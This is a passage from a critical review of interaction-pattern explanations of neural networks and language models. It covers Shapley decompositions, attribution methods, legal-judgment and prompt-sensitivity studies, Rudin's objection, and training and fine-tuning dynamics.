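They applied the method to two BERT models, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers that recognised a handwritten 3. In each case, the method found more shared patterns than separate searches did, and smaller patterns were shared more often. They inferred from the high similarity between the two image classifiers that there is probably "a set of ultimate interactions for a task" on which good networks converge.

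This inference is too strong, because the method rewards agreement and assumes from the start that the networks are similar. The separate searches give better evidence. They found 16 of 50 patterns in both BERT models, while two random lists of 50 would share only about one. A good test of the joint method would be to find the patterns two networks share and check how well those patterns fit a third network's masked scores.

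### What makes two patterns the same?

It is easy to tell whether two networks have the same pattern when they receive the same prompt, because the words are the same. It is harder with two different inputs. In the tests on faces, the researchers marked the same nine parts in every photograph, so {left eye, nose} always refers to matching parts. The motorbikes have matching wheels and seats, and the columns of a table match automatically.

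For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang narrowed the comparison further by using only boards with the same winning line, out of eight possible lines. The patterns recur between boards that already shared their most important feature.

Ordinary photographs don't come with matching parts. If the variables are squares in a grid, a network that recognises birds' heads anywhere will have different patterns when the head moves to another square, even though it uses the same knowledge. Li and Zhang report in a footnote that they can also extract transferable patterns without annotated parts, but this would still require a rule for matching the parts of one picture to those of another.

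Text has the same problem. Matching patterns by position makes little sense, because the second and fifth words of one sentence have nothing to do with those of another. Matching by spelling is more sensible. It would find {take, it, easy} wherever it appears, but it would miss "relax" and would treat "bank" as the same word in "river bank" and "savings bank". Matching by meaning would solve both problems, but someone would have to decide which patterns mean the same thing, and much of the concept would then come from that decision rather than from the patterns.

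Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between inputs only on the faces and motorbikes, so their result doesn't show that language models reuse patterns in different texts. One could test this by putting "take it easy" into 100 different sentences and measuring its joint effect in each, with the surrounding words left visible. Hiding all of those words would make the masked inputs nearly identical, and the effects would agree for that reason alone, as they did for "not" and "smart" in the sentences that Ren and colleagues compared.

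### Would people recognise the patterns?

Some published patterns are easy to understand. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to a model's score for "variation" as the next word. Others are stranger. "Virtually" and "virginia" together add 0.19 to the score for "min", and an OR pattern of "fly" and "airspace" subtracts 0.53 from the score for "rules".

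Li and Zhang show five examples in which the light, front wheel and middle frame jointly raise the score for "motorbike", while the handle, front wheel and front frame usually lower it. This is puzzling because, to a person, both groups are just parts of a motorbike. The negative effect may mean that the second group's parts repeat each other's evidence, so together they add less than the smaller sets inside the group would suggest. Such overlap is useful for understanding the score, but few people would call it a concept.

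Li and Zhang describe the patterns as partly aligned with human intuition, but they measured only networks and did not test people. Zhang and colleagues say that the patterns in language can be roughly understood as phrases, which "may differ from human intuition". Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can define mathematically what a human concept is, and they set the cognitive question aside.

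Examples chosen for a paper are weak evidence that the patterns are concepts, because the researchers pick meaningful words as the variables, and almost any two content words from one sentence look as if they could belong together. A simple experiment would show people a sentence, the model's next word, and two groups of words of the same size from that sentence, one a salient pattern and the other with an effect near zero. If people picked the salient pattern much more than half of the time, it would be reasonable to say that they recognise the patterns. If they didn't, the effects might still describe the network correctly, since a network may use combinations that make no sense to anyone, but "concept" would be a misleading name for the patterns.

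### Do patterns transfer better than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be a more fundamental part of what networks learn than neurons, the individual units inside a network. Their reasons are that the whole network encodes the patterns and that patterns transfer between inputs and models, while individual neurons "do not exhibit similar transferability".

The method uses only the network's output scores, so it can't locate a pattern even if a single neuron produces it. To find out whether a pattern is spread across the network, a researcher would have to switch off neurons and recalculate the effects.

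For the second part, Li and Zhang describe experiments on patterns but no corresponding experiment on neurons. The comparison would also need care because neurons, unlike input variables, don't have the same names in every network. Shuffling the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, would leave the network's scores and patterns exactly the same, but neuron 17 would now compute something different. Anyone comparing the original and shuffled networks neuron by neuron, by number, would wrongly conclude that nothing had transferred. Li and Zhang acknowledge that researchers can't directly align the inner features of different networks.

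Researchers can instead match neurons by what they respond to. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, *Rosetta Neurons*, which identified convolutional kernels (small filters that image networks apply across a picture) that express similar concepts in different networks. This is evidence that some inner features are shared, but it doesn't establish how many, or whether they are shared more or less often than patterns.

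Neurons may even have an advantage over patterns when it comes to comparing different inputs. A filter that responds to eyes can do so in any photograph, wherever the eye is, and researchers don't need to mark the eye first. A pattern of image patches doesn't carry over from one picture to the next in this way.

A fair comparison of interaction patterns and neurons would test both on the same pair of networks. Researchers would match each neuron in the first network to the neuron in the second that responds most similarly on one set of inputs, then check whether the match holds on new inputs. They would measure the patterns on the same new inputs and report a chance level for both neurons and patterns. They should also include directions in the activations and sparse autoencoder features, since a network may represent a concept with many neurons at once, which would make single neurons the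 weakest comparison.

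## What do the patterns reveal about a single decision?

Whether or not the patterns are concepts, they make it clear where attribution scores come from and what these scores leave out.

### Shapley values share each effect equally

Ren and colleagues use a theorem that they credit to Harsanyi. It says that a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in all the patterns that contain it:

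Shapley value of i = the sum of w(S)/|S| over every pattern S that contains i

If the words of a sentence are revealed one at a time in random order, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word appears. A pattern's effect enters the score when the last of its words appears. Each of its words is equally likely to be last, so each word's Shapley value includes an equal share of the effect.

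For the fictional scores of "take it easy", the effects were 0.1 for {take}, 0.5 for {easy}, 0.1 for {take, easy} and 1.3 for {take, it, easy}. The Shapley values are:

- take: 0.1 + 0.1/2 + 1.3/3 = 0.583
- it: 1.3/3 = 0.433
- easy: 0.5 + 0.1/2 + 1.3/3 = 0.983

The three numbers add up to 2.0, apart from rounding. The word "it" adds nothing unless both of the other words are present, but someone who saw only these numbers might think "it" is a mildly positive word.

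Different lists of patterns can give the same Shapley values. For example, when both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0, the scores x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁x₂ both equal 2, and each variable has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But the first score has two single-variable patterns with an effect of 1 each, while the second has one pattern of both variables with an effect of 2. If we hide x₂, the first score falls to 1 and the second falls to 0.

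If the variables were two documents in a loan application, the first formula would raise the score for each document, and the second would raise it only if both were there. An applicant who had lost one document would want to know which formula the bank used, but couldn't find out from the Shapley values.

### Scores for pairs and larger sets

Ren and colleagues compared their method with the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. These indices also redistribute the pattern effects, but they assign numbers to sets of variables as well as to single variables.

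The Shapley interaction index assigns to a set of s variables 1/(t − s + 1) of the effect of each pattern of t variables that contains that set.

The Shapley-Taylor index has a maximum set size. Sets up to that size keep their own effects. The index divides the effect of each larger pattern equally among its subsets of exactly the maximum size. With a maximum of two, the 1.3 for the full phrase goes to its three pairs, which get 0.433 each.

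| Set | Pattern effect | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.1 |
| it | 0 | 0.433 | 0 |
| easy | 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.5 |
| take, it | 0 | 0.65 | 0.433 |
| take, easy | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.533 |
| it, easy | 0 | 0.65 | 0.433 |
| take, it, easy | 1.3 | 1.3 | none |
| Total | 2.0 | 5.35 | 2.0 |

For single words, the Shapley interaction index is the same as the Shapley value. The index's total is much higher than the score because it counts the large patterns several times. The Shapley-Taylor index has the right total, but it gives {it, easy} a value of 0.433, although these two words have no joint effect when "take" is hidden. With a maximum of three words per pattern, it would return the original effects.

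### Fourteen methods as ways of dividing effects

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to many other attribution methods. It starts from the score's Taylor series, where the terms for a set of variables add up to that set's effect. It then works out what share of each term a method gives to each variable.

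One example is a network that recognises study rooms with the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. With all three objects present, the score is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3 and the desk and lamp 2/3 each. Occlusion-1, which hides one variable at a time and records how far the score falls, gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These add up to 9 because each object gets the whole joint effect.

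Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all terms of the series, give no part of an effect to variables outside its pattern, and divide each effect completely without counting it twice. Six of the fourteen methods meet all three conditions.

| What the method does, by their analysis | Methods |
|---|---|
| Divides each effect among the pattern's own variables | Shapley value, Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel |
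| Gives the whole effect to every variable in the pattern | Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference |
| Gives some of the effect to variables outside the pattern | Occlusion-patch, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Uses only the simplest terms of the series | Gradient × Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |

Even the six methods that meet the conditions can disagree about which variable matters more. Integrated Gradients, which averages the score's rate of change along a straight path from the baselines to the input, divides each term in proportion to the variables' exponents. In the earlier example, the score is 2x + xy², with x = 1, y = 3 and baselines of 0. The effect of {x, y} is 9. The Shapley value splits it equally, so x gets 6.5 in total and y gets 4.5. Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the 9 to y, because y is squared, so x gets 5 in total and y gets 6.

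The patterns alone aren't always enough to calculate the other methods' scores. In this example, if the term xy² were 3xy, the effect of {x, y} would still be 9, but Integrated Gradients would split it equally between x and y.

Gradient × Input doesn't fit the scheme as neatly as the table suggests. It multiplies each variable by the score's rate of change with respect to that variable at the input. Deng and colleagues say it gives each variable only its independent effect, which for the book would be 3. But at the input, with the desk and lamp present, the score rises by 5 for each unit of "book", so the method gives the book 5. Their description is correct for a Taylor series that starts from the input, but the pattern effects come from one that starts from the baselines.

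Experiments on polynomials and on a small network trained on handwritten digits tested seven of the fourteen formulas. The calculated scores differed from the real ones by at most 2.69 per cent. This was a fairly easy test, because the experiments used randomly perturbed copies of the input as baselines and kept only the first two orders of the series. They didn't cover the methods that pass scores backwards through the network, because the theorems for these mainly describe one layer at a time.

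The conditions are reasonable for a method meant to divide up a score, but not every method is meant to do that. Occlusion-1 gives "easy" a score of 1.9 in "take it easy" because the output score falls by 1.9 when only "easy" is hidden. It fails the third condition because it measures the effect of hiding a word rather than dividing up the score. Deng and colleagues themselves say that meeting their conditions doesn't make a method ideal.

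### A grammar classifier and the words "she was"

Ren and colleagues used patterns to look for the causes of mistakes made by a network trained on CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. In one sentence that the network misjudged, the words "she was" lowered the acceptability score, although they are correct English. In another, "John placed" lowered the score. The researchers call these "representation flaws" and say they caused the wrong predictions.

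I doubt this interpretation because of how the method calculates a pair's effect. It compares the scores of "she was", "she", "was" and no words, with the rest of the sentence hidden. "She was" is correct as part of a sentence but unfinished by itself. "John placed" is even less complete, since English speakers have to say what John placed and usually where. A network that had learned this would be right to give both fragments low scores. Larger patterns that include the missing words could then raise the score again.

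The researchers could have tested whether "she was" caused the mistake by replacing it in the complete sentence with other correct phrases, such as "she seemed", and checking whether the network still got the answer wrong.

### Do legal judgments rest on the right words?

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), from Zhang's group, is a much larger study of individual decisions. It examines whether language models that give the correct legal judgment do so for acceptable reasons.

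The researchers tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two models trained for law, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They used 100 random cases for each task, drawn from two English and three Chinese datasets. Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases per case as the input variables. The inference score was the sum of the log odds of the judgment's tokens.

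A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then gave each phrase one of these labels:

- Relevant phrases bear directly on the judgment.
- Irrelevant phrases, such as the time of day, do not.
- Forbidden phrases are misleading ones that should not affect the judgment, such as another person's actions.

The researchers count an AND pattern as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. They divide the effect of an OR pattern equally among its phrases and count only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. The final measure is the sum of the absolute values of the reliable effects, divided by the same sum for all salient effects. They report that more than half of the effects were unreliable in both the legal and the general models.

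In one case, Andy bit Charlie and slightly injured him, and then Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM correctly gave "Assault" as the judgment on Andy. These are some of the effects on its score:

| Pattern | Type | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | AND | 0.47 | reliable |
| bit | AND | 0.33 | reliable |
| bit, slightly injured | OR | 0.10 | reliable |
| with a shovel | AND | 0.93 | unreliable |
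| injuring | AND | 0.19 | unreliable |
| death | AND | −1.04 | unreliable |

The mention of Bob's shovel raised SaulLM's score for Andy's assault by more than the mention of Andy's bite did. Only 41.5 per cent of SaulLM's effects for this case were reliable, compared with 44.5 per cent for BAI-Law, which gave the judgment "Intentional Injury". The researchers conclude that SaulLM tends to associate certain words, such as the names of weapons, with crimes instead of identifying who did what.

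They may be right, and both models' low percentages are little better than chance. The experts labelled four of the ten phrases in this case as relevant, two as irrelevant and four as forbidden. If the strength of an effect were unrelated to these labels, about 40 per cent of the strength of single phrases and OR patterns would count as reliable, as would 31 per cent of the strength of AND pairs.

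But the measure can also give a good model a low result. Suppose "death" by itself has an effect of −1, because a death suggests a more serious crime than assault. When "hit" is also visible, the model attributes the death to Bob and stops counting it against an assault charge, so {hit, death} has an effect of +1. In the complete case the two effects cancel, so Charlie's death correctly has no effect on the judgment of Andy. Yet both patterns count as unreliable because they contain forbidden phrases, even though the model needs those phrases to attribute the death to Bob.

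Something like this may have happened with SaulLM. The three unreliable effects in the table add up to only 0.08, although their total strength is 2.16. The method hides the other nine phrases, including "bit", "hit" and "with a shovel", when it calculates the effect of "death", so the remaining text contains little information about who was responsible.

The measure can also overstate reliability. It ignores signs, so a relevant phrase that pushes the score in the wrong direction still counts as reliable. It can also count a bias as reliable. In a case where two men robbed Andy, SaulLM gave the judgment "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. One pattern, made up of Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", had an effect of 0.22 when he was a judge but 0.06 when he was a volunteer. The researchers present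 this as occupation bias, and it probably is. But the pattern contains a relevant phrase and no forbidden ones, so its effect counts as reliable.

The robbery case is the study's most convincing evidence because the researchers changed a word in the complete text and the judgment changed. They could have found this without calculating any patterns, but the suspicious effect of 0.19 for {a judge} gives a reason to try other occupations.

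They also found that positive and negative effects cancelled about 60 per cent or more of the total strength. They interpret this as ambiguity in the models' judgments, but real cases usually contain evidence on both sides. Most of the strength was in patterns of few phrases, which they say challenges the assumption that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. That doesn't follow, because the number of phrases in a pattern has no fixed relationship to the number of steps in the calculation.

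### The same question in a different format

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, by researchers at Tongji University, tested whether the patterns behind a decision persist when the prompt changes in trivial ways. The study covered 50 open language models and used multiple-choice questions from two datasets, ARC and MMLU. The input variables were the words of the question and its options. The rest of the prompt, such as the word "Answers" before the options, stayed visible and came in five versions that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

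One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The effect of {lay, eggs} hardly changed, from 0.6242 to 0.6076, but the effect of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594. (The researchers rescale the effects so that the strongest one for each prompt has a size of 1.)

When a new format changed a model's answer, about half of the salient patterns reversed their sign, as we would expect if the signs were random. Another 42.6 to 47.4 per cent kept their sign but more than doubled or halved in size. Only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the salient patterns were unstable.

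The researchers summarise this with Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS). For each pattern that is salient in either format, IPS divides the difference between the two effects by their average size, then averages the results over patterns, prompts and questions. A pattern that doesn't change gets 0, and one that reverses its sign always gets 2, the maximum. Scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the best score is poor, because for a single pattern that keeps its sign, 1.268 would mean that its effect grew or shrank by a factor of about four and a half.

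IPS was lower in these comparisons:

- Almost all models fine-tuned to follow instructions had lower values than the base models they came from.
- Larger models had lower values than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had lower values than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. This was still true when the researchers compared models with similar numbers of active parameters.
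- Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the values, and the first example usually made the most difference.

The ranking of the models barely changed with the threshold for salient patterns, and models with lower IPS tended to give more consistent answers. The main results were the same with open-ended questions and with paraphrased prompts.

These results suggest that IPS measures something real about the models, but some of the instability may come from the search method. The researchers used the AND-OR search, which Chen and colleagues had found could give very different lists for the same sentence and network. The main text doesn't report a control for this, such as changing the masked scores by tiny random amounts, repeating the search, and calculating IPS for the two lists.

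Large patterns had the highest IPS. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' "internal representation of complex patterns is highly unstable", but we would expect it from the arithmetic alone. Small independent shifts in the masked scores, like noise, add up to a larger shift in the effect when the pattern is larger. For an AND pattern of thirteen variables, as many as there are in the question about eggs, the typical shift in the effect is about 90 times the shift in each score.

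The researchers were surprised that fine-tuning, scale, dense architectures and worked examples mostly reduced the IPS of small patterns, which were already the most stable. The same arithmetic could explain this. If each of these factors made the masked scores somewhat steadier, the effects of small patterns would become noticeably steadier, but those of large patterns would still be mostly noise, so their IPS would stay near its maximum.

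A list of patterns for one prompt may not apply to the same question in another format. Two people could ask a model the same question in different formats, get the same answer, and receive quite different explanations for it.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should rely on explanations of this kind for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she recommends replacing black boxes, which are models whose workings are too complicated or too secret for people to follow, with models that people can understand directly.

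*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes, and opposes, Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to what the model calculates "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some inputs. Rudin adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which tenth, users can't trust any of them.

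Rudin also points out that an explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different features from the model. The example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that a formula can approximate COMPAS without using the same features.

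Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reports the argument that such maps may show what was relevant, but not how the model used it. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same for a single picture.

### Do exact matching and sparsity answer the objection?

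Zhang's group answers doubts about faithfulness by citing exact matching and sparsity. Ren and colleagues say that earlier explanation methods can't reproduce a network's outputs on masked inputs, while the patterns reproduce all of them. The legal study also cites both properties as mathematical support for treating the patterns as faithful explanations. If this argument holds, an explanation can be both faithful and short enough to read.

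The simplest version of Rudin's argument, that a fully correct explanation would have to equal the model, doesn't apply to the full list of effects. An explanation of one decision only has to be correct about that decision. The list is exactly correct about every masked state of one input, but it can't replace the model because it contains nothing about other inputs.

But only the complete list is exact. The readable list leaves out most of the effects, so Rudin's objection applies to it again. How serious this is depends on the size of the errors, especially the error for the complete input, which a user can check by adding up the listed effects and comparing the total with the model's score.

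Exact matching doesn't fully answer the point about COMPAS either. Unlike ProPublica's formula, the patterns come from running the model itself, so they can't include a column the model never uses. But calculating them for COMPAS would require permission to run the program on altered inputs. And since networks that work differently can have the same patterns, even a perfect match doesn't show how the model reached its decision.

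Patterns are more informative than saliency maps in the husky and flute example. Each pattern would have a separate signed effect on each of the two scores, and the patterns would distinguish parts that matter together from parts that matter separately. They still wouldn't show what the network recognised in those parts.

Sparsity also supports Rudin in one way. If the same few small patterns were enough for every input, a researcher could write them down as a simple formula and use that instead of the model. This seems unlikely to work for images and text, because different inputs have different patterns, but it is more realistic for tables of data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each column. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the simpler model 0.900, where AUC is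 the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

The additive model's score has only single-variable patterns, which anyone can read from its curves without running the model on masked inputs. For high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, that is a strong reason to accept the small loss of accuracy. The study's comparison of explanations can't show how useful joint patterns would be, because it first converts every explanation into an additive model.

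### What Andy's lawyer could conclude

With the complete list of effects for SaulLM's judgment, Andy's lawyer could work out exactly how the score for "Assault" would change if any of the ten phrases were hidden. Hiding "bit", for example, would remove every AND pattern that contains it, including the 0.33 for "bit" alone, but not the OR pattern of "bit" and "slightly injured". If every effect involving a phrase were zero, she could conclude that hiding it in this text would not change the score, whatever else was hidden.

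She could measure the effect of hiding one phrase with less computation by running the model once without it. The patterns would also show which phrases depend on each other, which could help her decide what to test.

She could not conclude from the 0.93 for "with a shovel" that the model had confused Andy with Bob. To test that, she would have to rewrite the complete case so that Bob used his fists, and see whether the judgment on Andy changed. A list containing only relevant phrases would not mean that the judgment was right, either. A model could base its judgment on the bite and the injury, ignore everything Bob did, and still apply the law incorrectly.

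## What do the patterns reveal about training and generalisation?

A network generalises if it does well on inputs it didn't see in training. Researchers usually measure this by the whole network's accuracy on a test set. But if the score for an input is a sum of effects, they can also ask which effects would help with new data, and when in training the network acquires them.

### Which patterns carry over to new data?

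Zhang and colleagues test whether a pattern generalises by looking for it in a second network. They divided the training pictures of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, into halves. They trained a VGG-16 image classifier on each half, then split both networks' scores for the same picture into patterns. They count a salient pattern in the first network as generalisable if it is also salient in the second and pushes the score in the same direction, since the second network learned it from different pictures.

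For each order (the number of variables in a pattern), the generalisable share is the sum of the generalisable effects divided by the sum of all salient effects. After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), this share was more than 70 per cent for single-variable patterns and 32.75 per cent for six-variable patterns. Across all orders, it was 42.7 per cent for positive effects and 31.6 per cent for negative ones.

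These percentages should be compared with the overlap expected by chance at each order. Ten variables allow only ten single-variable patterns. If eight of them were salient and positive in each network, two unrelated networks would share 80 per cent of them on average. There are 420 possible AND and OR patterns of six variables. If each network had 20 of these at random, two networks would share about 5 per cent of them on average, and only half of those would agree in sign. Relative to chance, then, sharing a third of the six-variable effect may be more impressive than sharing 70 per cent of the single-variable effect.

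Large patterns would also agree less often even if the two networks had learned the same things, because the networks will differ slightly in every masked score. If these differences are independent, they become about 1.4 times as large in the effect of a single variable and 8 times as large in the effect of six, by the same arithmetic as for noise. A good control would be to train two networks on the same half of the pictures from different random starting values. If these two networks also shared only a third of their six-variable effect, the low figure would have little to do with unseen data.

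The difference between positive and negative effects may partly reflect the order (size) of their patterns. If small patterns are mostly positive, positive effects will look more generalisable overall, even if sign makes no difference among patterns of the same size.

*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) uses a single network and compares each pattern's average effect on training inputs with its average effect on test inputs. Small patterns again carried over better than large ones. This comparison is closer to the ordinary meaning of generalisation, but it requires matching the variables of different inputs, which is difficult for photographs and text.

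### Small patterns first, large patterns later

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024) first reported that the patterns change in two phases during training. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* found the same phases in image classifiers, two small versions of BERT and a network for 3D shapes.

Before training, when the network's parameters are random, most of the strength is in patterns of medium size. In the first phase of training, medium and large patterns fade, and patterns of a few variables come to dominate. In the second phase, the network acquires larger and larger patterns. This phase starts at about the time the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on test data begins to diverge from the loss on training data, which is a common sign of overfitting.

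Zhang and colleagues saw the same sequence when they followed a VGG-16 for 256 epochs, using 200 pictures that weren't in its training set. After 8 epochs, most of the strength was in patterns of one or two variables.

Ten variables have 10 AND patterns of order one, 210 of order six and one of order ten. If the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the typical size of an effect would grow with its order, and the typical sizes would add up to about 14 at order one, 1,680 at order six and 32 at order ten. The papers call this shape, thick in the middle and thin at both ends, a spindle. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the non-generalisable patterns in trained networks also form a spindle, while the strength of generalisable patterns decreases as order increases.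 This fits the idea that non-generalisable patterns are a kind of noise.

It is less certain that the first phase "removes" patterns. The researchers count only salient effects, and they divide the strength of each order by the average across orders. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, an effect is salient if it is at least 3 per cent of the average gap between the full score and the score with everything hidden. That gap normally grows as a classifier learns. If it grows from 1 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.3, and a large pattern with a constant effect of 0.1 is no longer counted. The network may therefore have learned strong small patterns without unlearning the large ones.

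The link between the second phase and overfitting also needs care, because a wider gap between training and test loss doesn't mean the network is getting worse. If the training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 while the test loss falls from 1.1 to 0.7, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the network does better on new data. Some of the large patterns it learned in that time may be useful. The VGG-16 experiment also suggests this, since six-variable patterns were weak after 8 epochs, and by epoch 256 the second network shared about a third of their effect.

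*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) adds that, in complex networks, different training examples usually start to overfit at different times. It therefore suggests tracking the large patterns for each example and, when they start to grow, removing that example from training or stopping early. This would be valuable if it improved test accuracy more than the usual practice of stopping when the test loss stops falling, which takes much less computation to monitor.

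### A proof based on falling noise

The same paper, presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, offers a mathematical explanation of the two phases. It treats the score for one input as a weighted sum, as in the causal graph. Each pattern has a trigger, which is on or off, and a weight, which is its effect. The proof covers AND patterns, and the researchers extend it to OR patterns by swapping "visible" and "hidden". It assumes that:

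- Training moves the weights towards the effects that the network has when training ends.
- Noise in the network's parameters disturbs the triggers. The disturbances are independent, and their variance is 2^|T|σ² for a pattern T, so it doubles with each extra variable.
- The noise level σ² falls during training.

At each point in training, the network is supposed to have the weights that minimise its expected squared error under the current noise. This error has two parts:

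expected error = average of (final score − weighted sum)² over all masked states + the sum of 2^|T|σ² · w(T)² over all patterns T

The first part falls as the weights reproduce the final scores more closely. The second penalises large weights, more heavily for larger patterns. Larger patterns also do less to reduce the first part, because a pattern of k variables contributes to the score in only one of every 2^k masked states.

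If the score has only one pattern, with k variables, the best weight is the pattern's final effect divided by 1 + 4^k σ². The table shows this weight as a fraction of the final effect at different noise levels.

| Noise level σ² | One variable | Three variables | Five variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.001 | over 99% | 94% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

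As the noise falls, the small pattern appears before the large one, as in the second phase. The full theorem gives a formula for all 2^n weights together. The researchers state that the advantage of small patterns in this formula always shrinks as the noise falls. In the main text, they support this claim with calculations for different numbers of variables, but they refer to written proofs for most of the other results.

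The researchers explain the first phase much more loosely. They describe it as the random initial patterns giving way to the best weights for a high noise level, but they don't derive how this happens. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* claims to have proven the dynamics, but the researchers' slides for the paper say more fairly that they prove them "under certain assumptions".

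The proof depends mostly on its assumption about noise. The researchers motivate this assumption with a lemma showing that noise added to the scores produces noise of variance 2^|T|σ² in each effect. But noise of a fixed size in the effects would add the same expected error whatever the weights were, so the best weights would be the final ones from the start. The weights shrink only because the proof puts the noise in the triggers, where a larger weight amplifies it. Noise in a network's parameters could plausibly act this way, but the lemma doesn't show that it does.

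The paper cites an earlier proof from the group that fits the assumption. It shows that Bayesian neural networks, whose parameters remain partly random after training, tend to avoid complex patterns.

To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers took the salient patterns of the fully trained network as the final effects. For each epoch, they chose the σ² that best matched the measured strengths at each order. The theoretical and measured curves look very similar, but the main text doesn't quantify the error. Matching a whole curve with a single number is a real test, but it falls short of a prediction because the researchers supplied the final effects in advance and fitted a new σ² for every epoch. A stronger test would be to estimate the noise levels from the first few epochs, or measure them separately, and then predict the rest of training. The researchers could also check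 whether the theory fits better than a simple blend of the early and final curves, which also has one adjustable number per epoch.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof doesn't address overfitting, because it allows the final effects to take any values. The formula would have the network learn large patterns late even if every one of them were a correct rule that worked perfectly on new data. The proof may explain why large patterns take longer to learn, but only experiments can show whether they generalise poorly.

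### Adversarial training gives fewer patterns

Ren and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks needed fewer patterns than normally trained ones, and that their patterns were more similar from one network to another. Li and colleagues cite another of the group's studies, which found that high-order patterns are less robust to adversarial changes in the input. Training against such changes might therefore be expected to weaken high-order patterns.

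This supports a link between few patterns and robustness, which is different from generalisation. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a network with fewer and more widely shared patterns may still make more mistakes on a normal test set.

### Fine-tuning removes patterns, then adds them

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* uses interaction patterns to study why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sometimes helps a language model and sometimes harms it. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The training data were Reddit comments labelled with emotions, legal questions, and general instructions with answers written by people. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

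The study sorted the patterns behind the first token of the answer into three groups. Preserved patterns existed before fine-tuning and remained throughout. During fine-tuning, removed patterns disappeared and newly emerged patterns appeared. For each group, the study measured how much of the total strength was generalisable and how much remained after positive and negative effects cancelled.

Most removals happened in a short first stage, within about 1,000 training steps. The removed patterns were mostly large, almost none were generalisable, and their effects nearly cancelled out. The preserved patterns were mostly small, and in most cases more than half of their strength was generalisable. After the first stage, many new large patterns appeared while the gap between training and test loss grew. Their effects also mostly cancelled out. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes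 noise and rarely teaches a model reliable new patterns.

"Generalisable" has a different meaning here from the one in the VGG-16 experiment. The second model has a different architecture, but the researchers fine-tuned it on the same data, so a misleading detail that both models memorised would count as generalisable. For the legal questions, the two models were different sizes of Qwen2.5, so they may also have shared much of their earlier training. For Gemma, the researchers had no second model and measured only cancellation.

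The comparison is especially biased against removed patterns, because the researchers looked for them in a second model after it had also been fine-tuned. If both models originally had a pattern and fine-tuning removed it from both, the pattern would count as non-generalisable, even though the models matched on it before and after fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested whether the preserved patterns are the "backbone" of the model's predictions. They added up the effects of each group of patterns, turned each sum into a probability for the correct token, and found a lower test loss for preserved patterns than for removed ones. This result mostly repeats the finding about cancellation, because a group whose effects add up to zero has log odds of zero and a probability of 0.5, however important its patterns are when some words are missing.

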